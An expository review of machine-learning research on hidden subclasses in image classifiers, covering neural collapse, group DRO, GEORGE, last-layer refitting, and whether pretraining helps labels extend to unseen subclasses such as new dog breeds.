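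Xue and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why networks lose subclass distinctions. In the model, each image is the sum of a part for its label, a part for its subclass, some background and random noise. In their example, the labels are "dog" and "cat", and the subclasses are fluffy and non-fluffy. They prove that every network with the lowest possible loss gives identical features to every dog image in the training set, but some of these networks can still tell fluffy dogs from non-fluffy ones in new images.

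This is possible because the inputs have many more dimensions than there are training images. A network can use the noise in each training image to cancel out its fluffiness exactly. New images have different noise, so the cancellation fails and the fluffiness shows up in the features. But among the networks with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights doesn't represent fluffiness at all. Ordinary training tends to favour simple solutions, and Xue and colleagues conjecture that this is why networks eventually unlearn the subclasses. They haven't proved that ordinary training reaches the solution with the smallest weights.

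These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, whose subclasses remained distinct after 1,000 epochs. The loss may explain the difference, since Yang and colleagues used ordinary classification training. Which subclasses share a label may also matter, since a dog is easier to separate from an airplane than a bicycle is from a motorcycle. Neither team varied the loss and the labels separately on the same measure, so it isn't clear which matters more.

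### Preventing collapse

The simplest remedy is to add a loss that rewards the network for telling individual images apart. When Xue and colleagues did this, subclass accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 26.1% to 41.4%.

Chen and colleagues add a similar term that pushes apart images with the same label. If the term's weight is too low, the features stay collapsed, and if it is too high, images with different labels start to mix. They also point out that training has to keep similar images close together as well as spread images out. If a network can place images anywhere, swapping the features of a poodle and a Dalmatian leaves the loss unchanged, so the poodles could end up scattered among the other dogs.

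They therefore used altered copies of each image and an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Their full method raised subclass accuracy by an average of 11.1 points over plain supervised contrastive training. Removing the altered copies lowered accuracy by 35.4 points.

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out exactly how much weight the extra loss needs. They give weight $\alpha$ to a loss that ignores the labels and $1 - \alpha$ to the supervised contrastive loss. With $m$ labels and many images per label, the best solution avoids collapse if and only if

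$$\alpha > \frac{m}{m - 1 + e^{m/((m-1)\tau)}}.$$

With ten labels, $\alpha$ must exceed 0.549 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.804 at a temperature of 0.9. At a temperature of 0.1, a common choice, a very small $\alpha$ is enough. The formula predicted the spread of features well in experiments on CIFAR-10.

However, features can avoid collapse in this sense without representing subclasses. In the best solution that Lee and colleagues derive, the features of any two images with the same label are equally far apart, so a poodle is as far from another poodle as from a Dalmatian. Their analysis, like the proofs of neural collapse, assumes that training can place each image's features freely. A real network may well group the poodles because they look alike, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

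Better separation of subclasses doesn't always improve accuracy on the coarse label, either. Chen and colleagues clustered features to guess the hidden subclasses, following Sohoni and colleagues' GEORGE, and then trained a classifier to do well on its worst group. On the CelebA portraits, their clusters matched the true groups only slightly better than GEORGE's (24.8 against 24.2 on a 100-point scale), but their worst-group accuracy was 89.4%, compared with GEORGE's 55.0%. On skin-lesion images, their method found the groups slightly better than plain supervised contrastive training did, but had a slightly lower worst-group score.

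### Unlabelled subclasses and unseen ones

In all the tests of subclass recovery above, the training set included images of the subclasses. In the photo app example, this is like training a network on Chihuahuas labelled "dog" and then using a probe to pick out the Chihuahuas. Two questions remain about a subclass missing from training, such as Dalmatians: whether the features distinguish them from other dogs, and whether the network labels them "dog".

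Success with Chihuahuas doesn't show whether the network's features distinguish Dalmatians from other dogs, or whether it will label Dalmatians correctly. Features that separate the trained breeds by size and ear shape may not encode spots. If the network chooses the label with the nearest average, its answer depends on where the Dalmatian's features fall, and neural collapse describes only the features of the training images. Collapse could even help with labelling, because if every new breed also landed on the "dog" average, the network would label them all correctly, though a developer could no longer use the features to tell the breeds apart.

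Studies disagree on whether collapse extends beyond the training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) concluded that it occurs only on the training set, while Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) found that it extends to test images and new classes (both cited by Yang and colleagues). Su and colleagues reported near-chance novelty detection. This is a worse outcome than either a clean collapse or a clean separation, because images of unseen subclasses often landed near the wrong label's average.

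Lee and colleagues come closer to testing new classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with different values of $\alpha$, then fitted linear probes for the classes of 11 other datasets, including dog breeds and bird species. Average accuracy was 68.0% with no weight on the extra loss, 69.1% with equal weights and 63.1% when the labels were not used in training. So reducing collapse raised accuracy by only about one point, even though the theory predicts total collapse with no weight on the extra loss.

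One reason may be that they measured collapse in the output of a small extra network, which they removed before fitting the probes. The features fed into that network may have collapsed much less. The probes also had labelled examples of every new class, so the experiment shows that the features were useful for learning new classes, but not that an old label would have extended to them.

A more recent result suggests that networks can learn well-organised features from very coarse labels. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks on ImageNet photographs with between 2 and 64 labels and compared their features with about 4.7 million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. Features learned from as few as eight labels matched the human judgements better than features learned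 from all 1,000 classes. The coarse-trained networks also beat much larger models such as CLIP.

The main labels came from the features of networks already trained on other tasks, so they carried some of that earlier learning. But Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends with hand-made labels and with categories from WordNet. The score is a bigger limitation for the question of subclasses, because it compares distances across 1,854 kinds of object. A network could score well by placing animals near animals and tools near tools, even if it couldn't distinguish two breeds of dog.

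The most direct evidence on unseen subclasses comes from Su and colleagues. They first trained networks on subclass names, which strongly favors preserving subclass differences, but this hardly changed the accuracy gap for most of the networks.

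## Repairs that keep the network's features

If a network has learned the right features and only weights them badly, a developer can repair it with little retraining by keeping the features and refitting the last layer. Santurkar and colleagues used BREEDS to test this directly on unseen subclasses. They trained networks on half of each label's subclasses, froze the features, and refitted the last layer on labelled photographs of the other half. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy this recovered for ResNet-50, with accuracies given as percentages.

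| Benchmark | Trained subclasses | Unseen subclasses | Unseen subclasses after refitting | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 | 58% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 | 69% |
| Living-17 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 | 81% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 | 75% |

The last column is the gain from refitting divided by the original gap. On Entity-13, for example, refitting recovered 16.8 of the 29.0 points lost, or 58%. Entity-13 has the lowest share partly because it had the least to recover. Accuracy after refitting was higher on Entity-13 than on Entity-30 or Non-living-26.

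These gains are large, given that refitting changed none of the features. Features learned from gibbons and orangutans evidently carry a lot of information about gorillas and chimpanzees. Santurkar and colleagues also tested subclasses that were less like the trained ones, and the features were informative about those too. Before refitting, accuracy was considerably lower on these subclasses than on the more similar ones, but afterwards it was about the same, so the extra drop in accuracy seems to have come from the last layer.

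The repair would work less well in practice than these figures suggest. Santurkar and colleagues trained the new last layer on the whole training set for the new subclasses, with about as many images per subclass as the network had for the old ones. They also picked the best of 13 learning rates (the size of each training step) by accuracy on the test images, which inflates the result somewhat. Even so, networks trained entirely on the new subclasses did better.

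It is also unclear what the new last layer learned. It may have given more weight to features that all apes share, as the wrong-weighting explanation predicts. But with so many labelled gorillas, it could have learned that a feature peculiar to gorillas, such as a black face, means "ape". Testing the refitted layer on gibbons and orangutans again could help settle this, since weights based on shared features should still work on them. Santurkar and colleagues report its accuracy only on the new subclasses.

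Better features might close the rest of the gap, but the evidence from adversarial training is mixed. Mild adversarial training raised ResNet-50's post-refitting accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points across the four benchmarks, but lowered that of the smaller ResNet-18 by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

### Which layers need to change

Developers can also retrain parts of a network other than the last layer. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one block of layers at a time on a small set of labelled images from the new data and froze the rest. Retraining a middle block worked best on Living-17 and Entity-30, where the subclasses change. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the kinds of face and bird stay the same but appear with each gender or background in different proportions, and retraining the last layer worked best. In every case, retraining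 the best single block beat retraining the whole network, which can overfit when new images are scarce.

The Living-17 and Entity-30 tests have a flaw. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains all the subclasses in both benchmarks, so none of the subclasses was really new to them. But this should have made the existing features more suitable for the "new" subclasses, and refitting the last layer still wasn't the best repair.

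Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, based on a two-layer network whose new inputs vary in directions that the training inputs never did. Changing the first layer can make the network respond to those directions after very few examples, whereas a new last layer can only recombine what the first layer already computes. By this reasoning, a breed that differs from the training dogs in some entirely new respect needs new features, while one that combines familiar traits in an unfamiliar way may need only new last-layer weights.

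Networks also sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They fitted a new classifier on selected features from every layer, not just the last, and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. So even when refitting the last layer fails, an earlier layer may still compute features that a new classifier could use.

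### Training for the worst group

Most repairs target subclasses that are rare in training, and the standard test for them is Waterbirds, a dataset made by Sagawa and colleagues. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network that classified these images by background alone would get 95% of them right.

The method they tested on it, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average penalty over all images with the average penalty in the worst group:

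$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. Suppose 99% of the training dogs are Labradors, with an average penalty of 0.1, and 1% are Chihuahuas, with an average penalty of 2. A change to the network would raise the Labradors' penalty to 0.2 and lower the Chihuahuas' to 0.5. Ordinary training rejects this change, because the overall average would rise from 0.119 to 0.203. Group DRO accepts it, because the worst group's penalty would fall from 2 to 0.5.

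The training procedure keeps a weight for every group. At each step it raises each group's weight according to that group's current penalty, rescales the weights to add up to one, and then uses them to adjust the network. Groups with a high penalty therefore count for more and more until the network improves on them.

With the usual training settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. It did much better with a far stronger penalty on large weights. Stopping training early worked about as well, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images for the two penalties, in percent.

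| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual penalty | 60.0 | 41.1 |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 76.9 | 41.1 |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and size adjustment | 90.5 | 87.8 |

With the usual penalty, a large network can fit almost every training image. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the maximum in the formula leaves training almost no loss to reduce. With the strong penalty, the network can't fit everything, so the training objective determines which errors remain. On Waterbirds, ordinary training got only 35.7% of the training images right in its worst group, while group DRO got 97.5%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) makes the more general point that weighted training may hardly change a very large network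 unless something limits what the network can fit.

Networks overfit small groups more, so the size adjustment in the last row adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's penalty, where $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. At $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. At $C = 4$, the adjustment was too large, and performance on the large groups fell.

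Sampling every group equally often is simpler and gets most of the benefit of group DRO on images. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. But on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence contradicts or follows from the other, equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO scored 77.7%. Equal sampling can still leave groups with unequal penalties because some are easier to fit than others.

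### When nobody has marked the groups

Group DRO requires a group label for every training image. In hidden stratification nobody has recorded these labels, so Sohoni and colleagues designed GEORGE to estimate them.

One model of how labels hide subclasses starts with a list of yes-or-no attributes for each image, such as whether the bird is a waterbird and whether the background is water. Every combination of attributes is a subclass. The attributes determine a set of underlying features, with some random variation, and the features determine the image. The label depends on only some of the attributes. In the Waterbirds dataset, it depends on the bird, so the background creates hidden subclasses within each label.

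In this model, a classifier may do badly on a subclass for two reasons. The subclass may look so much like examples with another label that no classifier could do well on it (inherent hardness), or it may be too rare to affect the average penalty. The constructed case described earlier is an example of rarity, and group DRO solves it almost perfectly. Knowing the subclasses can therefore repair the damage done by rarity, but not by inherent hardness.

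The model also suggests why a neglected subclass should be possible to find. If two subclasses had exactly the same features, the last layer would treat them identically and be equally accurate on both. So when accuracy differs greatly, the features must differ too.

GEORGE first trains an ordinary network on the coarse labels. Within each label, it then compresses the images' features to fewer dimensions and clusters them. Standard clustering tended to miss small clusters, which are often the rare subclasses that matter most, so Sohoni and colleagues choose the number of clusters automatically, split the clusters further to look for smaller ones, and filter out splits that seem spurious. Finally, GEORGE trains a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

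On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%, compared with 89.3% for group DRO trained with the true groups. GEORGE did worse there because its clusters mixed groups. It reliably found a cluster containing at least 88% of the blond men, but blond men could make up as little as 14% of that cluster. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from a large pretrained network, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 87.3%, but results on the other datasets got worse.

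GEORGE did not improve classification of skin lesions from photographs. For lesions that needed a biopsy, the AUC was 0.875 with ordinary training, 0.876 with GEORGE and 0.875 with group DRO on known subclasses. Poor clustering can't be the reason, since even training on the known subclasses didn't help. These lesions may be hard to classify from a photograph, since doctors also needed more than their appearance to diagnose them.

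The clusters were still useful as a warning. Almost half of the benign photographs contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify and raised the overall AUC to 0.957. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also separated out a cluster of mostly biopsied benign lesions, without having been given that category. At least 77% of the lesions in this cluster had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster.

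More recent methods use the network's errors to find groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) trains a tree-shaped network that sends each image down an "easy" or a "hard" branch, depending on whether the network classifies it correctly. The next round of training uses the branches as provisional group labels. Across five benchmarks, the tree consistently isolated the minority groups, and its worst-group results were competitive with those of the best existing methods. Users can also see which branch a new image took. But an image of an unfamiliar breed still goes down one of the branches learned from the training images.

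### Refitting on balanced images

Group DRO and the second step of GEORGE retrain the whole network, so their success doesn't show whether the original features were good enough. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). They train a network as usual, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. Each fit includes a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

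On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. The table compares the worst-group accuracy, in percent, of DFR and group DRO on four datasets. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and its groups depend on whether a comment mentions, for example, a religion.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
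|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

Group DRO can change every weight in the network, while DFR changes only the last layer, yet they score about the same except on MultiNLI. This is strong evidence that ordinary training had already learned adequate features for these rare groups. However, all the networks were pretrained on ImageNet or large amounts of text, and this pretraining may have supplied many of the features. DFR needs group labels for only a small validation set.

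DFR changed the network's behavior much less when the shortcut was present throughout the dataset. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture more than shape, so they are likely to label a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". On images with such conflicts, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on pictures with their textures removed raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. The refitted network kept more of its accuracy on ordinary photographs, scoring 65.1% compared with 60.3% for the fully trained one.

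### Where the gains stop

Some later work claimed that refitting is a "free lunch" for rare groups, helping even when the new examples are just as unbalanced as the old ones. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tested this most carefully, varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the refit, while keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting gave significant gains only when its examples were better balanced than the training set, and did harm when they were worse balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after refitting at a given ratio had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained at the same ratio.

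On the standard versions of the four datasets, refitting on equally unbalanced images either lowered worst-group accuracy or made no clear difference. The earlier "free lunch" results came from unrecognized balancing. One method, for example, weights each image in proportion to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the first network's probability for the correct label. At $\gamma = 4$, an image with $p = 0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one with $p = 0.9$. Images that the network gets wrong come disproportionately from rare groups, so this weighting in effect rebalances the groups without group labels.

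The same paper tested whether refitting works by undoing neural collapse and found no support for this. Even after more than three times the usual amount of training, the features on these benchmarks hadn't collapsed.

Equal group sizes aren't always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. All these methods also assume that a group will look the same in use as it did in training. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, even an extension of group DRO that allows for more extreme mixes of groups makes this assumption.

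### A subclass with no images

Papers on these methods usually don't consider groups that are missing from the training data. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) states that all groups occur in the training, validation and test data, and that only their proportions in training are uneven. But *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) allows for groups with no training images, an extreme case it calls perfect spurious correlation.

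The reason for leaving them out is easy to see in the formulas. If subclass $g$ has $n_g$ training images with an average penalty of $\bar{\ell}_g$, reweighting gives it a weight $w_g$ and minimises

$$\sum_g w_g\, n_g\, \bar{\ell}_g.$$

When $n_g$ is small, a large $w_g$ can make up for it. When $n_g$ is zero, the whole term is zero whatever the weight.

In the hairless dog example, a labelled hairless dog has a penalty of 2.13 under the fur rule and 0.13 under the leg rule. If it is one training image in a thousand, the two rules differ by only 0.002 in average penalty, and a slight advantage elsewhere could outweigh that. If reweighting gives it half the weight, the difference is 1, and training will clearly favour the leg rule. If the training set has no hairless dog, the difference is zero and reweighting cannot change it.

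The other methods are also limited to the subclasses in their data. Group DRO protects against any mix of the groups it trained on, so on Waterbirds it covers every mix of the four groups but not a new kind of bird. GEORGE can't form a cluster from images it doesn't have. DFR can use a new subclass only after someone adds labelled images of it to the refitting set.

Reweighting could still indirectly help with a subclass that is missing from the training set. If the set had a few short-haired breeds, giving them more weight might make the network rely less on fur, which could help it recognize a hairless dog. But the developer would have to guess in advance which breeds in the set resemble the missing one in the relevant way.

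## Does large-scale pretraining close the gap?

Reweighting can't teach a network about a breed missing from its training set, but a developer can start from a network already trained on a much larger collection of images. This pretraining can use images with human labels, or images with captions, as in image-text models such as CLIP. It can also be self-supervised, meaning that the network learns from unlabelled images, for example by giving similar features to altered copies of the same photograph.

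The developer then adapts the pretrained network to the coarse labels by full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, or by linear probing, which freezes the features and fits only a new last layer. In the experiments below, both methods use labelled images of only the trained subclasses, so neither needs labelled images of gorillas.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) reports that full fine-tuning, which can improve the features for the task, was more accurate than linear probing on familiar kinds of image but less accurate on unfamiliar ones. On images like those in the training set, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and linear probing 82.9%. On ten sets of less familiar images, including the unseen subclasses of Living-17 and Entity-30, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%.

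### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Suppose a network measures two things in an image, $x_1$ for a shaggy coat and $x_2$ for a spotted one. It combines them into one feature, and the last layer multiplies that feature by a weight $v$ to give a "dog" score:

$$s = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2).$$

Pretraining has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so both coats count equally. Every training dog is shaggy ($x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$) and should score 1. The new last layer starts at $v = 0$.

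Linear probing raises $v$ to 1. A spotted dog from an unseen breed ($x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$) then also scores 1, which is correct. Fine-tuning raises $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 1, but $b_2$ does not change because $x_2$ is zero in every training image. If the steps are small, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends with $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$. The shaggy dogs then score 1, but the spotted dog scores only 0.79 because fine-tuning fitted the last layer to features that had changed only for shaggy dogs.

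Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove it happens in two-layer linear networks when the pretrained features are good and the new inputs vary in directions the training inputs did not. With perfect features, linear probing makes no error on such inputs, while fine-tuning makes some error at every point in training, so stopping early can't remove it. Fine-tuning does better on familiar inputs when the features are imperfect, because it can correct the features there.

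Their remedy is to fit the last layer first (linear probing) and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, linear probing already sets $v$ to 1, which leaves no training error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. A real network still has some training error after linear probing, but much less, so fine-tuning should change its features less.

Measurements on Living-17 only partly support this. Fine-tuning moved the features of trained subclasses by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unseen subclasses by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, presumably because subclasses such as gorillas and orangutans share many features, so changing the features of one also changes those of the other. The two-stage method provides clearer support, since it moved the features only about 6% as far as ordinary fine-tuning and did better on unseen subclasses.

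The advantage of linear probing also depends on good features, as the theory requires. When Kumar and colleagues started from an older self-supervised network with worse features, fine-tuning scored 71% on the unseen subclasses of Living-17 and linear probing scored 66%.

### Results on BREEDS

For the main experiments on Living-17 and Entity-30, Kumar and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs with MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method. They also tried two CLIP networks on Living-17. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on trained subclasses, then on unseen ones, with the gap in brackets.

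| Benchmark and pretrained network | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 97.1 → 77.8 (19.3) | 96.5 → 82.2 (14.3) | 97.8 → 82.6 (15.2) |
| Living-17, CLIP ResNet-50 | 94.7 → 67.3 (27.4) | 94.7 → 78.6 (16.1) | 95.6 → 77.0 (18.6) |
| Living-17, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 97.8 → 81.5 (16.3) | 97.5 → 87.6 (9.9) | 98.0 → 86.1 (11.9) |
| Entity-30, MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 93.6 → 60.7 (32.9) | 90.6 → 63.2 (27.4) | 93.7 → 62.3 (31.4) |

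Without pretraining, ResNet-50 had gaps of 34.2 points on Living-17 and 38.1 on Entity-30. Pretraining narrowed the gap in every case, and on Living-17 it could cut the gap by more than half. But the best network in the table, CLIP ViT-B/16 with linear probing, still made about five times as many errors on unseen subclasses as on trained ones.

How a developer adapts the network can matter as much as the pretraining. With the CLIP ResNet-50, full fine-tuning lost more than half of the reduction in the gap that linear probing preserved. Both methods scored 94.7% on the trained subclasses, so a developer who checked only those would have had no reason to avoid full fine-tuning.

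Pretraining helped much less on Entity-30 than on Living-17. Without pretraining, refitting the last layer on labelled images of the unseen subclasses had reached 86.0% on Living-17 and 77.6% on Entity-30. Linear probing on the pretrained features came close to the Living-17 figure without any such labels, but fell 14 points short on Entity-30. Perhaps this is because Entity-30 has broader labels, such as "fruit". A network can learn from unlabelled photographs what bananas and strawberries look like without learning that they belong together.

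Some of the shortfall came from the last layer. Linear probing included a penalty on large weights, and Kumar and colleagues normally chose its strength by accuracy on trained subclasses. When they chose it by accuracy on unseen subclasses instead, that accuracy rose from 63.2% to about 69% on Entity-30. The features and labelled training images were the same, so choosing by accuracy on trained subclasses had missed a better last layer, as the underdetermination explanation would predict. The better penalty may have lowered accuracy on trained subclasses.

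### Groups that are absent from training

The gains from pretraining look larger beside those from other methods. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical records. Their types of subpopulation shift come from a formula for the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

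Here $x_{\text{core}}$ stands for the features that define the label, and $a$ for any other attribute, such as the background. The first fraction stays the same between training and use. Class imbalance distorts $P(y)$, while spurious correlation and attribute imbalance distort the second fraction.

For an absent group, $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ is zero in training. If the attribute never occurs with any label, the second fraction is zero divided by zero, so it is undefined in the training data. The classifier has to rely on the core features, and the formula assumes that these are the same for every subclass. This assumption is plausible for a dog on a new background but less so for a hairless dog, whose breed changes some of the features a network would use to recognise a dog.

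Yang and colleagues found no general improvement over ordinary training on the three datasets with groups absent from training: Living-17, NICO++ (60 kinds of object in various settings), and a set of ImageNet photographs with altered backgrounds. Their version of Living-17 has no subclass annotations, so the "worst group" is the coarse label on which the network did worst. Ordinary training scored 27.7% on it, and 16 other methods scored between 24.3% and 33.1%. The method that reached 33.1% did slightly worse than ordinary training on NICO++, so its gain may not carry over to other absent groups.

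Yang and colleagues also rebalanced the training of the features and the last layer separately. Rebalancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1% on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and by 11.9% on those dominated by class imbalance. On datasets with absent groups, rebalancing either part lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4%.

### Bigger pretraining sets

Yang and colleagues then varied the pretraining and tested the effect on Waterbirds, NICO++ and CheXpert. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the task was to detect any disease, and the smallest group had 506 of the 167,093 training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent, after ordinary training on each dataset without group labels. SWAG is a collection of Instagram pictures labeled with hashtags, and LAION-2B is a collection of captioned web images.

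| Network and pretraining | Pretraining images | CheXpert | NICO++ | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labelled ImageNet | 1.2 million | 59.2 | 40.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT-B, labelled ImageNet | 1.2 million | 40.4 | 33.3 | 49.4 |
| ViT-B, labelled larger ImageNet | 14 million | 47.5 | 50.0 | 69.9 |
| ViT-B, SWAG hashtags | 3.6 billion | 52.5 | 50.0 | 82.7 |
| ViT-B, self-supervised on ImageNet | 1.2 million | 43.4 | 40.0 | 63.9 |
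| ViT-B, original CLIP | 400 million | 42.2 | 33.3 | 26.5 |
| ViT-B, CLIP on LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 49.2 | 30.0 | 45.2 |

They conclude that larger and more diverse pretraining sets improve worst-group accuracy. The results for the three ViT-B networks trained on labels or hashtags support this, but those for the CLIP networks don't. The original CLIP used over 300 times as many images as the ViT-B trained on labelled ImageNet, yet scored 23 points lower on Waterbirds. CLIP may have learned good features that fine-tuning then damaged, or its captions may have taught it to attend to backgrounds; the table is consistent with either explanation.

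The NICO++ figures need to be read with caution. Most are simple fractions such as a third, two fifths or a half, which suggests that the worst group contained only a handful of test images. That group may also not have been one of those absent from training.

On the chest X-rays, the ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.2 million everyday photographs beat every ViT-B, including the one pretrained on 3.6 billion. Refitting the last layer on images balanced by label made far more difference than the choice of pretraining, raising all six ViT-B networks to between 69.7% and 72.3% and the ResNet-50 to 75.4%. Every group of patients appeared in training, though, so these results are evidence about rare groups and don't show what web-scale pretraining would do for a disease missing from the X-ray training set.

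More recent work suggests a compromise between fine-tuning and linear probing. In *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) adapted a CLIP ViT-B/16 with 16 labelled photographs per ImageNet class. They tested it on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on four sets that show ImageNet classes in unfamiliar forms, such as sketches.

| Layers adapted | Ordinary photographs | Unfamiliar sets, average | Gap |
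|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 71.5 | 60.7 | 10.9 |
| Last layer and top four feature layers | 73.4 | 61.8 | 11.6 |
| All layers | 72.3 | 59.3 | 13.0 |

Adapting the top four layers gave better accuracy than either extreme on both kinds of image. It is hard to know when to stop, though, without labelled examples of the unfamiliar kind. Wang and colleagues retrieved related images from the web and measured how much accuracy each version of the network gained on its training images and how much it kept on the retrieved ones. They chose the version with the highest harmonic mean of the two, which favours a balance. For example, 20 and 2 points have a harmonic mean of 3.6, while 10 and 10 have a harmonic mean of 10.

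These tests change how familiar classes look, so they don't measure how well the method works on unseen subclasses. For a coarse label such as "dog", a web search would probably return breeds missing from the training set. That would help the developer, but those breeds would no longer be entirely new to the system.

### Had the network already met the subclass?

The same problem affects the pretraining results on BREEDS. Its photographs come from ImageNet, so the MoCo-v2 network had already been trained on photographs of gorillas and chimpanzees before Kumar and colleagues tested it on these "unseen" apes. CLIP's training data very probably included them too. The gap may therefore be smaller because pretraining covered the missing subclasses, not because the network became better at extending a label to new ones.

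Kumar and colleagues note that pretraining used no labels for the unseen subclasses, and their theory starts from features learned on data that include inputs like those in the later test. The network could learn from unlabelled photographs what gorillas look like, but not that people call them apes. The last layer still had to extend "ape" from gibbons and orangutans to gorillas, so the result shows that a label can extend to new subclasses when the features already cover them. This is uncertain for CLIP, because captions in its training data may have labelled gorillas as apes.

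The pretraining experiment by Su and colleagues supports the objection. Their pretraining classes did not include the unseen test subclasses, and pretraining narrowed the accuracy gap by only 2.3 points, though the calibration gap fell from 19.2 to 12.8. On Living-17, where pretraining had included the unseen subclasses, the accuracy gap narrowed by about 20 points. This contrast is suggestive at best, because the two experiments also differed in their labels and pretraining methods. Prior exposure isn't enough on its own, since the Entity-30 pretraining also included every subclass and the gap stayed above 27 points.

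However, some evidence suggests that CLIP's accuracy on unfamiliar versions of ImageNet classes doesn't come mainly from having very similar pictures in its training set. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) retrained CLIP after removing every training image that was more similar to the test images than ImageNet's own training images are. CLIP lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than comparable networks trained on ImageNet.

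So near-copies of the test images don't explain CLIP's success. But ImageNet contains gorillas, so a filter set at ImageNet's level of similarity to the test images would leave many ordinary gorilla photographs in the training data. The experiment therefore leaves open whether CLIP recognizes a subclass because it trained on other, less similar images of that subclass.

Labels seem able to extend better to unseen subclasses even without prior exposure to them. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) trained generative classifiers from scratch on Living-17 and Entity-30, so the classifiers had no earlier exposure to the unseen subclasses. A generative classifier learns what images with each label look like, then chooses the label that best accounts for a new image. At the same accuracy on trained subclasses, these classifiers were more accurate on unseen ones than the standard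 networks Santurkar and colleagues tested, especially on Entity-30.

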